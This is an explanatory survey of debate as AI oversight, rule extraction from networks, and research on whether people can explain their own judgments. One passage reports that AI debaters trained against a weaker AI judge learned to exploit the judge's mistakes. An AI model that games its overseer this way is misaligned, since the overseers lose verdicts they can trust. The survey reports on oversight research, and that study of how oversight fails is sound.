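The theorem also leaves practical problems. With d rounds, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gives a useful signal, compared with qᵈ if Bob picks one of q subclaims at random each time. Splitting a 1,024-step proof into halves gives ρ = q = 2, which saves nothing. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims per round. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the right answers in advance, so training may not find him.

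An intuition fails the stability condition if it depends on many details all being right. The judgment that White has a forced win in a chess position fails because every Black reply must lose. If Black has 30 legal replies, ρ is 30 at that move alone. A doctor's impression is much more stable if it draws on dozens of separate signs and would stay the same even if several of them were mistaken.

Besides a stable argument, Alice needs to know the right answer to every subclaim she uses, and a person has to be able to judge the last one. A translator may be sure about a sentence but have no view about its parts. The networks that predicted race from chest X-rays usually did almost as well with any one of nine squares as with the whole image. A majority vote of nine squares that all agree is very stable, with ρ = 1.8, but no radiologist can say whether the network is right about a single square.

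### Experiments with judges

Most of the evidence that debate helps judges comes from cases where the debaters know something that is easy to state. In a common design, the debaters can read a story and the judge can't, so an honest debater can quote the decisive sentence. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up three studies that made this comparison, in which judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

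An earlier experiment with the same set of stories found no benefit from debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports some possible reasons why the later experiment succeeded: its judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters and could continue for as long as they wanted.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without the hidden text. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

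| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People, debate, with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate, unlike consultancy, helped people significantly, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that change was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When similar AI judges discussed a case in a group, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

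Other work from 2025 and 2026 examines the limits of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and a proposed answer, and so has to check an answer rather than recover a hidden text. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, though success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Elasky and others found that, without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Another, by Wells and others, trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

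None of these experiments isolates knowledge that is hard to state. A reader can learn that supersonic airliners flew from a single sentence, but can't acquire a translator's sense of what sounds right that way. A direct test would use experts whose verdicts are much better than their explanations, and compare debate with asking each expert how confident they are. The physics debates come closest, since honest debaters sometimes relied on a feel for the problem. But those experiments were small, and the researchers hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws that the debaters missed.

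## Extracting explicit rules from a judge's decisions

An expert who can't explain their verdicts has still given them, and researchers can work from the verdicts alone. Rule extraction treats the judge as a black box, without using the judge's own account or looking inside the brain or the weights, and aims only to match the verdicts. The steps are the same for a person and for a network:

1. Describe each case by a list of features, such as whether the black king is in the centre.
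2. Collect the judge's verdicts on many cases.
3. Fit a readable rule to some of them.
4. Count how often the rule and the judge agree on the remaining cases.

The result of the last step is the rule's fidelity:

fidelity = (new cases where the rule and the judge agree) / (all new cases).

Fidelity measures agreement with the judge and not with the truth, so a perfect copy of a bad judge scores 100%.

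The rule is often a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, describe ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that builds such trees from examples. At each point it picks the question that removes the most uncertainty about the verdict, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

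where p is the share of cases with the verdict "yes". Suppose 50 of 100 chess positions are won, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A question about the king divides them into two groups of 50, with 40 wins in one and 10 in the other. The uncertainty within each group is 0.72 bits, so the question has removed 0.28. ID3 compares this with every other available question, asks the best one, and repeats the process within each group.

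High fidelity means little if the judge nearly always gives the same verdict. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) fits rules to 243 small networks that control simulated creatures, and leaves out any network that chose one action at least 90% of the time. A rule that always picked that action would have matched such a network in at least 90% of cases.

### A vote of 21 features

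Suppose a judge says yes whenever at least 11 of 21 features are present. In arithmetic, the whole policy fits on one line:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁ ≥ 11,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

Now suppose we want the policy as a list of sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the verdict, whatever the other features are. Take a case with exactly 11 features present. Its reason must include all 11, because if it left one out, that feature might be absent, and the total would be only 10. The same reason can't cover any other case with exactly 11 features present, since the other case lacks at least one of them. The list therefore needs a separate entry for every way of choosing 11 features from 21:

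21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716.

At 50 entries per page, the list fills about 7,000 pages. A decision tree needs 705,432 endpoints, one for each entry and just as many for the "no" verdicts. Any single verdict is still easy to explain. If 14 features are present, we can name any 11 of them, and anyone can check the explanation by counting.

Accepting some errors makes the tree smaller, but not by enough. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, a tree that tests five features per case agrees with the vote only 67% of the time. Testing up to 11 features raises this to 77% but requires 924 endpoints. A small tree agrees with the vote much more often when the features tend to agree with each other. This seemed to be true of the nine squares of a chest X-ray for the networks that predicted race.

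Most of the tree's size comes from repetition, because branches with the same count so far continue separately. If branches can rejoin, the diagram needs only one question for each combination of features present and features absent so far. Each of these two counts can run from 0 to 10 before the verdict is settled, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 questions. A very long extracted rule may therefore only mean that the person extracting it lacked a concept, in this case a running total.

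### How hard it is to find a short reason

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is for a computer to answer several questions about a model's verdict, comparing decision trees, linear models and neural networks. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so the vote of 21 is a linear model with equal weights.

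| Question about a verdict | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many cases with these features get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

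"Fast" means polynomial time. The other labels mark problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Finding the smallest reason for a linear model's verdict only requires ranking the features by weight. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the threshold is 7 and every feature is present. The two largest weights add up to 8, so those two features are enough to decide the verdict, but no single feature is.

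The answers on a decision tree's path to a verdict are a sufficient reason for that verdict, but some of them may be unnecessary. For example, if a tree tests for A, then tests for B on both branches, and outputs yes whenever B is present, the path to a yes includes the answer about A although B is enough. Checking whether a reason is sufficient is fast for a tree, so a program can quickly remove unnecessary features one at a time until no more can be removed. A different set of features might be smaller, but finding the smallest set is NP-complete.

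With a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is hard, because the checker has to rule out every combination of values for the other features that would reverse the verdict. Finding a small reason is like a very short debate. One side names a set of features, the other looks for values of the remaining features that would reverse the verdict, and the judge runs the network once to decide who is right. Problems of this form belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ.

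Answering the last question in the table gives shorter but weaker reasons. In the vote of 21, seven present features make a yes 97% likely if each of the other 14 is set by a coin toss. For linear models, a program can't in reasonable time count exactly how many settings of the remaining features give a yes if the weights are large, but it can approximate the number well. Under standard assumptions, no general method can approximate it efficiently for neural networks.

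*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) places these results among the earliest of their kind. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) later addressed similar questions for models that add up separate functions of the features, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) did so for models that combine several simpler ones.

All these labels describe the worst case. No method is likely to be fast on every network, but a network that someone has actually trained may or may not be hard to explain. For example, the reasons are easy to find in a network that computes the vote of 21, and with only 21 features, a computer can try all 2,097,152 subsets. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case results have this limit, and that they study single verdicts rather than what a model has learned overall.

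The definition of a sufficient reason is also stricter than most people would want. The verdict must stay the same whatever values the other features take, even if they produce an X-ray that no human body could. *Hard to Explain* (2024) therefore studies explanations that only have to hold for realistic inputs. Neither version helps if the features are single pixels, since a list of 400 decisive pixels gives a radiologist little to check.

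### Networks copied into trees and formulas

Copying a program that acts, rather than one that classifies pictures, poses an extra problem. A tree trained on a network's decisions will sometimes choose differently, which can lead to a situation the network never encountered and the training data don't cover. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared ways of copying networks, including one that addresses this problem. That method first fits a simple "student" model to the network's decisions. It then runs the student, records the situations the student reaches and what the network would do in each, and refits the student on all the data collected so far. On the simple control tasks and the simulated robots, this worked better than copying from the network's own runs.

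They made about 40,000 students, including linear formulas, trees and small networks. On the simple control tasks, the students almost always matched the original. On simulated robots and Atari video games, even the best copying method produced students that fell short on average. Small networks tended to do best on the control tasks, and trees on the Atari games. Simpler students sometimes earned higher scores than more complex ones.

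One of the linear students shows what a successful extraction looks like. In the Mountain Car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The student computes three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

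At the bottom of the valley, where p is about −0.5, the student pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009 units per step. Otherwise it pushes right, unless the car is already near its top speed in that direction. So it mostly pushes the way the car is already going.

Results are less clear on larger tasks. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a decision tree with 100 endpoints to copy a network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree agreed with the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations. If the disagreements were independent, it would match ten decisions in a row about 9% of the time. Agreement rose to 99.9% when a match within the top three choices counted. Neither figure measures how much harm the disagreements do, because a second choice might be almost as good as the first or might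 overload a line.

Adding capacity did not make the copy accurate. A forest of 100 trees, with about 190,000 decision points and endpoints in total, agreed with the network's first choice only 63.3% of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds call this counterintuitive, since a forest can represent more complicated policies than a single tree.

Some extracted trees are too big for a person to read, but a verification program can still check their properties. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each tree has about 1,800 decision points when limited to 15 questions per decision, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. As with the vote of 21, a single decision is much easier to explain than the whole policy. Following one decision takes at most 15 or 20 steps, while reading the whole policy would take days. The program can check the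 whole tree, but its conclusions apply to the original network only where the tree and the network agree.

Kohler and colleagues estimate how hard it is to follow one decision from the time a computer takes to choose an action, and how hard it is to read the whole program from its written-out size. They report that these measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with human readers, but they did not check this by having people read the 40,000 programs. Researchers also disagree about what counts as readable. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* argues that even a tree with five questions is harder to follow than a short formula, because the reader has to trace every path separately.

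*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) proposes making a tree smaller by cutting branches and testing the result after each cut, to show how much performance is lost. But *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) warns that a small tree can perform badly when it imitates a complex policy, because it uses its few questions ineffectively. The network may make many fine distinctions that hardly matter, and a tree that copies them has fewer questions left for those that do. The small rule that performs best on a task may therefore imitate the network poorly.

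An imperfect copy is especially risky when used to explain the original's decisions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) copies an agent into a tree, then uses the tree to explain the agent's behaviour. With a tree like the one for the power grid, more than a fifth of the explanations would be for an action the network didn't rank first.

### A one-minute lesson in chick sexing

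Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching. Professional sexers do this by opening the chick's vent and looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. They look for about half a second and are right more than 98% of the time. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that in many cases experts say they have no idea how they decide, and compares them with chess players who just see the next move.

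Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to put the skill into words. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in 18 photographs. Looking only at the regions he circled, they noticed that the bead bulged in males and was flat or hollowed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of the difference.

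They turned this into a single page of instructions that took about a minute to read. The page described where to find the bead and how to tell a male's, which looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, from a female's, which looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Thirty-six students and university staff with no experience classified the photographs twice, in a different order each time. Only one of the two groups read the instructions between rounds.

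| Judges | Correct on the 18 photographs |
|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% |
| The same novices after the instructions | 84% |
| Novices without instructions, first try | 59.0% |
| Novices without instructions, second try | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% |

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the professionals relied on the same contrast, but part of the agreement may come from the photographs themselves. In one, the angle made a female's hollow bead look round, and all five professionals got it wrong. Anyone judging by the bead's shape would probably make that mistake.

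The novices had not become experts. The experiment didn't test whether they could handle live chicks, or do so at a rate of a thousand an hour. Professionals who work with live chicks can squeeze the bead to see how its shape changes, which a photograph doesn't allow. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and when Biederman and Shiffrar weighted them by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Four of the five professionals tested had retired.

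The last few percentage points of accuracy matter a great deal in this job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than about 97.2% of the time to earn anything. On 1,000 birds, a sexer who was right 89.8% of the time would have owed the hatchery $26.72, while one who was right 99.4% of the time, the average of the best rates the professionals reported, would have earned $7.84.

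The professionals estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and years to learn the rare types. One put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think experts recognise unusual birds by type, because the simple contrast isn't visible in them. If so, the skill is a short rule with a long list of exceptions, and the instruction sheet contained only the rule. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of the rare types could speed up the rest of the training.

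The case is weaker evidence for inexpressible knowledge than people often assume, because some of the sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", though none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. But the researchers didn't extract the rule from the sexers' decisions alone. They needed Carlson to show them where to look, and Biederman had studied a published figure of the same photographs on and off for almost two decades without working out the difference.

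### Chess endings with a perfect judge

Donald Michie, an early AI researcher in Britain, thought that experts could state only a small part of what they knew, and that the more complex the skill, the less they could state. He and Jean Hayes-Michie wanted to turn "know-how" into "say-how" by having a program infer rules from examples, since experts teach apprentices mostly through examples. Michie (1982) describes an early success with the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight, in which the ID3 algorithm built decision trees for patterns that chess masters recognise easily but that were effectively impossible to program by hand.

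In the 1980s, the method still depended on people to supply the features. A tree can test whether the knight is pinned only if someone has already defined a pin. Michie and Hayes-Michie note that human experts also had to invent the intermediate concepts that divide a large problem into manageable parts. Later researchers have looked for such concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero, and others have fitted equations to neural networks in search of scientific laws.

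To see how far people could get, the Michies turned to chess endings that a computer had solved completely. The computer scientist Ken Thompson had built a database for king and two bishops against king and knight. For any position, it shows whether White wins with perfect play, in how many moves, and which move is best, but it gives no general reasons. It is an ideal judge for anyone extracting rules, because it never makes a mistake and can supply as many examples as they want.

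John Roycroft, whom the Michies call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending and then took a test of his play. He achieved "at least partial mastery" but couldn't master the whole ending. He had expert knowledge of similar positions and access to perfect verdicts, so a shortage of examples can't explain why he fell short. A teachable set of rules may still exist, since the result comes from one person, who may have lacked a useful concept.

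The next ending, two bishops against a queen, has about a hundred million positions even after allowing for symmetry. The researchers took one of the longest winning lines from the database and asked 13 grandmasters to divide it into phases of play, as a first step towards describing a strategy. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. The Michies thought the complexity had intimidated the others, though some may just have been too busy to reply.

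The Michies concluded that machines would have to invent the concepts as well as the rules. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote two programs for this, Duce and Cigol, and the Michies reported good progress in getting them to structure problems automatically. In the vote of 21, such a program would have to invent the running total after seeing only the features present and the verdict. The Michies' long-term aim, which was harder, was a program that could also teach its new concepts to people who had never had them.

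## How well people explain their own judgments

Asking experts how they decide is much quicker than collecting thousands of their decisions and fitting rules to them. It sometimes works, as when Heimer Carlson circled the part of a chick that he looked at. But people also answer such questions fluently when they are wrong, and psychologists have argued for half a century about how often that happens.

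### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own judgments. In most of their studies, they changed one thing in a situation, measured whether it changed people's responses, and then asked people whether it had influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

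In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Eight such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

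Those answers may have been partly right. If 10% of students name the expected word without a cue and 20% do so with one, about half of the cued students who name it would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their cues may have been only one of several causes, and that people may have been right to think something else mattered more.

People also credited things that had no detectable effect. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

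Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would. Someone might therefore say they thought of Tide because it is their mother's favourite detergent, rather than because they had seen a word pair about the sea. As evidence, they note that people who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause happens to be plausible.

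These studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected mistakes. They also admit that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many such studies test awareness badly. They say a good test should cover whatever directly affected the decision, come as soon as possible afterward, give people enough cues to remember it, and not be distorted by things like embarrassment. They think the researchers in the stocking study asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers usually look at items from left to right, and may prefer each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. With identical stockings, that rule leads to the pair on the right. A shopper who followed it and said "quality" would be describing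 the comparison correctly. Newell and Shanks compare this with someone who views a different flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings in this way, so the explanation is a guess. Even if it is right, it would show only that the shoppers accurately reported what they were thinking. The pair they chose was no better than the others, so nobody else had reason to buy it for its quality. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of weak tests but reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

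### Explaining a choice they didn't make

Some experiments avoid the dispute about what counts as a cause by creating situations where the reason a person gives cannot be the real one. The most famous involved patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. After this operation, an experimenter can show a picture to only one half, and usually only the left half can speak.

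In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This explanation came from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow.

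Gazzaniga thinks that everyone's brain has an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for what the person does. The case of P.S., a split-brain patient, shows that a person can confabulate without hesitating. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because surgery had cut off the speaking half of his brain from information about the real cause of his actions.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how people with intact brains explain their choices. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women, chose the more attractive face in each pair and explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and still had not detected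 70% after the experiment. The effect is called choice blindness.

Some people explained a swapped choice by naming features that only the rejected face had, which can't have caused the choice. Others named features missing from the photograph they were holding, which suggests that they were remembering something about the face they had actually chosen. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations for swapped and real choices didn't differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were, so a listener can't rely on these qualities to tell whether an explanation is confabulated.

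People who make up reasons for a choice they didn't make may still have had real reasons for the choice they did make. Someone may choose a face for a reason, forget it, and describe the photograph in front of them when asked. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting can't be the whole explanation. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confabulation to decisions with only weak internal support, which may explain why other experiments find that people know their reasons quite well. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports differences in pupil size that suggest some participants may also register a swap without mentioning it.

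### Running out of reasons

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues looked for verdicts that people would keep even when they had no reasons left. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes their unpublished study, in which students at the University of Virginia judged a story about sex between a brother and sister and another about cannibalism. The students also had the chance to drink juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to sign away their soul after death. For comparison, they judged whether a man may steal to save the life of someone he loves, a dilemma that Haidt expected them to reason about normally.

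*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* recounts interviews about a story in which siblings had sex willingly and safely. When a student said that the siblings might have deformed children, the experimenter replied that they had used contraception. The experimenter dismissed each further reason in the same way until the student stopped offering any. Haidt calls this state moral dumbfounding. He took it as evidence that intuition produces moral judgments, and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards.

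In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues replied that the students had reasons, which the experimenters had wrongly discounted. Many people who hear the story don't believe the assurance that the siblings will come to no harm, so for them harm remains a reason. People may also think it wrong to take a serious risk even if no harm results. Few would say that two people who played Russian roulette and survived did nothing wrong. And a student who falls silent after an experimenter has rejected every argument may only have given up on convincing the experimenter.

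Some people may still have no reason to give. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn that incest is wrong without hearing anyone discuss why, because anyone who brings it up meets disgust and a change of subject. Even a Scottish parliamentary committee rejected a petition to legalise incest without discussing it. According to *Just wrong?*, this could also happen outside morality, with any category that people learn to apply without considering the reasons for it. A translator who senses that a sentence is wrong but can only say "I don't know, it just is" may be accurately reporting that they have no reason.

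### Comparing stated reasons with fitted rules

Some researchers fit a rule to a judge's decisions and compare the weight it gives each feature, or cue, with the judge's own rating of that cue's importance. Judges' explanations do better in some of these studies, but early results were discouraging. In a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers, which Newell and Shanks discuss, the stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.34. Judges tended to exaggerate the importance of minor cues and understate that of major ones.

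Newell and Shanks think that part of this mismatch comes from the method. They give the example of a doctor who uses obesity and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. If an experimenter invents patients in whom the two are unrelated, the doctor may rely sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. The doctor will rate both as very important, but each will have only a moderate weight in the fitted rule.

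People can also recognise a rule that they can't state accurately. In a study from 2000, doctors decided whether to prescribe a drug for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at charts of the weights fitted to the decisions of 12 doctors, including their own, and picked the three charts that seemed most like theirs. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. But in similar studies, the fitted weights almost always predicted new decisions better than the weights the judges stated. The judges' decisions seemed to depend on something they couldn't explain.

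Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used a more careful version of this method. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic for the homes. The simplest model predicts that people tend to choose the option with the higher weighted sum of its attributes. Morris and colleagues also fitted models with three common shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full sum. Older studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people's self-knowledge look worse than it was.

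After making their choices, participants reported their weights and said which shortcuts they had used. In a separate test, observers saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer that person's weights and shortcuts, with a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
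| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correlation for observers' guesses | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| Participants who reported the right method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The participants outperformed the observers, which is hard to explain if people only infer their reasons from their behaviour or common sense. The correlations were also higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

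The task was well suited to self-report. The attributes already had names, so participants didn't have to discover an unnamed influence, such as the position of a pair of stockings. The experimenters also told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would report accurately when the real cause is prominent and plausible, as the size of a home is, but they had not expected people to do better than observers.

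The fitted weights are an extracted rule, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence about how people chose. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about introspection didn't predict who would do well. An expert who feels self-aware may therefore explain a decision no better than one who doesn't.

### Thinking aloud

Most of these studies asked people about their decisions afterwards. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that researchers should instead have people say whatever comes to mind as they work, without trying to explain it. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", and a listener can check each number. But asking "Why did you do it that way?" may lead the person to construct an answer that was never part of the calculation.

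Thinking aloud would be less useful if it changed how people think. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), although it tended to slow people down. When researchers asked people to describe or explain their thoughts, performance improved. Asking for explanations therefore makes sense if the aim is a better answer, but the explanations come from a different process from the one people would have used in silence.

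The near-zero effect shows that thinking aloud barely disturbs people's work, but they may still leave out things that mattered. Someone doing multiplication can report intermediate results, but a chess master who recognises a pattern, as Simon described, may notice only the move it brings to mind and not what prompted it.

Nisbett and Wilson retell a 1931 experiment that shows how easily people can miss what prompted an idea. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Many said the idea had just come to them, and fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questions. Maier had first given some of them a useless hint, a weight twirled on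 a cord. All of those people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

### When words get in the way

Putting a judgment into words can make it worse. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, the people who had described him succeeded 25 percentage points less often. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

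Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories. Their first plan accidentally swapped two tasks, so people described the robber straight after the video instead of 20 minutes later. A participating laboratory noticed the mistake, and the organisers decided to test both orders. The original researchers had also used both, in separate experiments.

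| Order of events | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Video, description, wait, photographs | −22 points | −4 points (31 laboratories) |
| Video, wait, description, photographs | −25 points | −16 points (22 laboratories) |

When the description came just before the photographs, all 22 laboratories found an effect in the same direction. When it came straight after the video, the effect was so small that every laboratory's margin of error included zero, and only the combined results showed a difference.

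The robber's photograph was always among the eight, so people who failed to pick him may have remembered him less well or just been less willing to pick anyone. Among the people who made mistakes, those who had written a description were less likely to accuse an innocent man, which suggests more caution. To tell the two explanations apart, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, added sets of photographs without the robber. Describing him immediately made no significant difference to how well people could tell him from innocent men, but describing him after 20 minutes made them worse at it. The later descriptions contained fewer distinctive details and more that would fit any of the faces.

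Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, also found poorer discrimination after people gave an ordinary description. But Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, used the 20-minute wait with 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults. They concluded that describing the criminal lowered correct identifications in both age groups only because it made people more reluctant to choose. The fall in correct identifications is well established when the description comes late, but its cause remains disputed.

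Explaining a preference may change it. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Wilson and Schooler thought the students had come up with reasons that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their preferences to fit.

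People can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, so the result doesn't show that the second group chose jams they would enjoy less. The effect of giving reasons also seems to depend on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) found that it made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating uncertain quantities.

Some researchers have concluded that people should leave complex decisions to unconscious thought. In a 2006 experiment, 60% of people chose the best car after a distracting task, compared with 25% after careful thought. Newell and Shanks point out that people should also choose better after distraction than when they decide immediately. Otherwise, the result may only mean that the conditions for careful thought were poor. They found that experiments rarely showed distraction beating both careful thought and immediate decisions.

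An easy precaution against these effects is to record an expert's verdict before asking for reasons. If the expert then changes the verdict, both versions are available to compare with the outcome.

### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. This would explain why reasons are a poor record of how someone reached a verdict. People readily find arguments for their own side and don't examine them very hard, but they are more demanding of other people's arguments.

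In 2016, Mercier, Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall used a version of the choice-blindness trick to test how people evaluate their own arguments. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer. So people who produce reasons carelessly can still be good at checking them.

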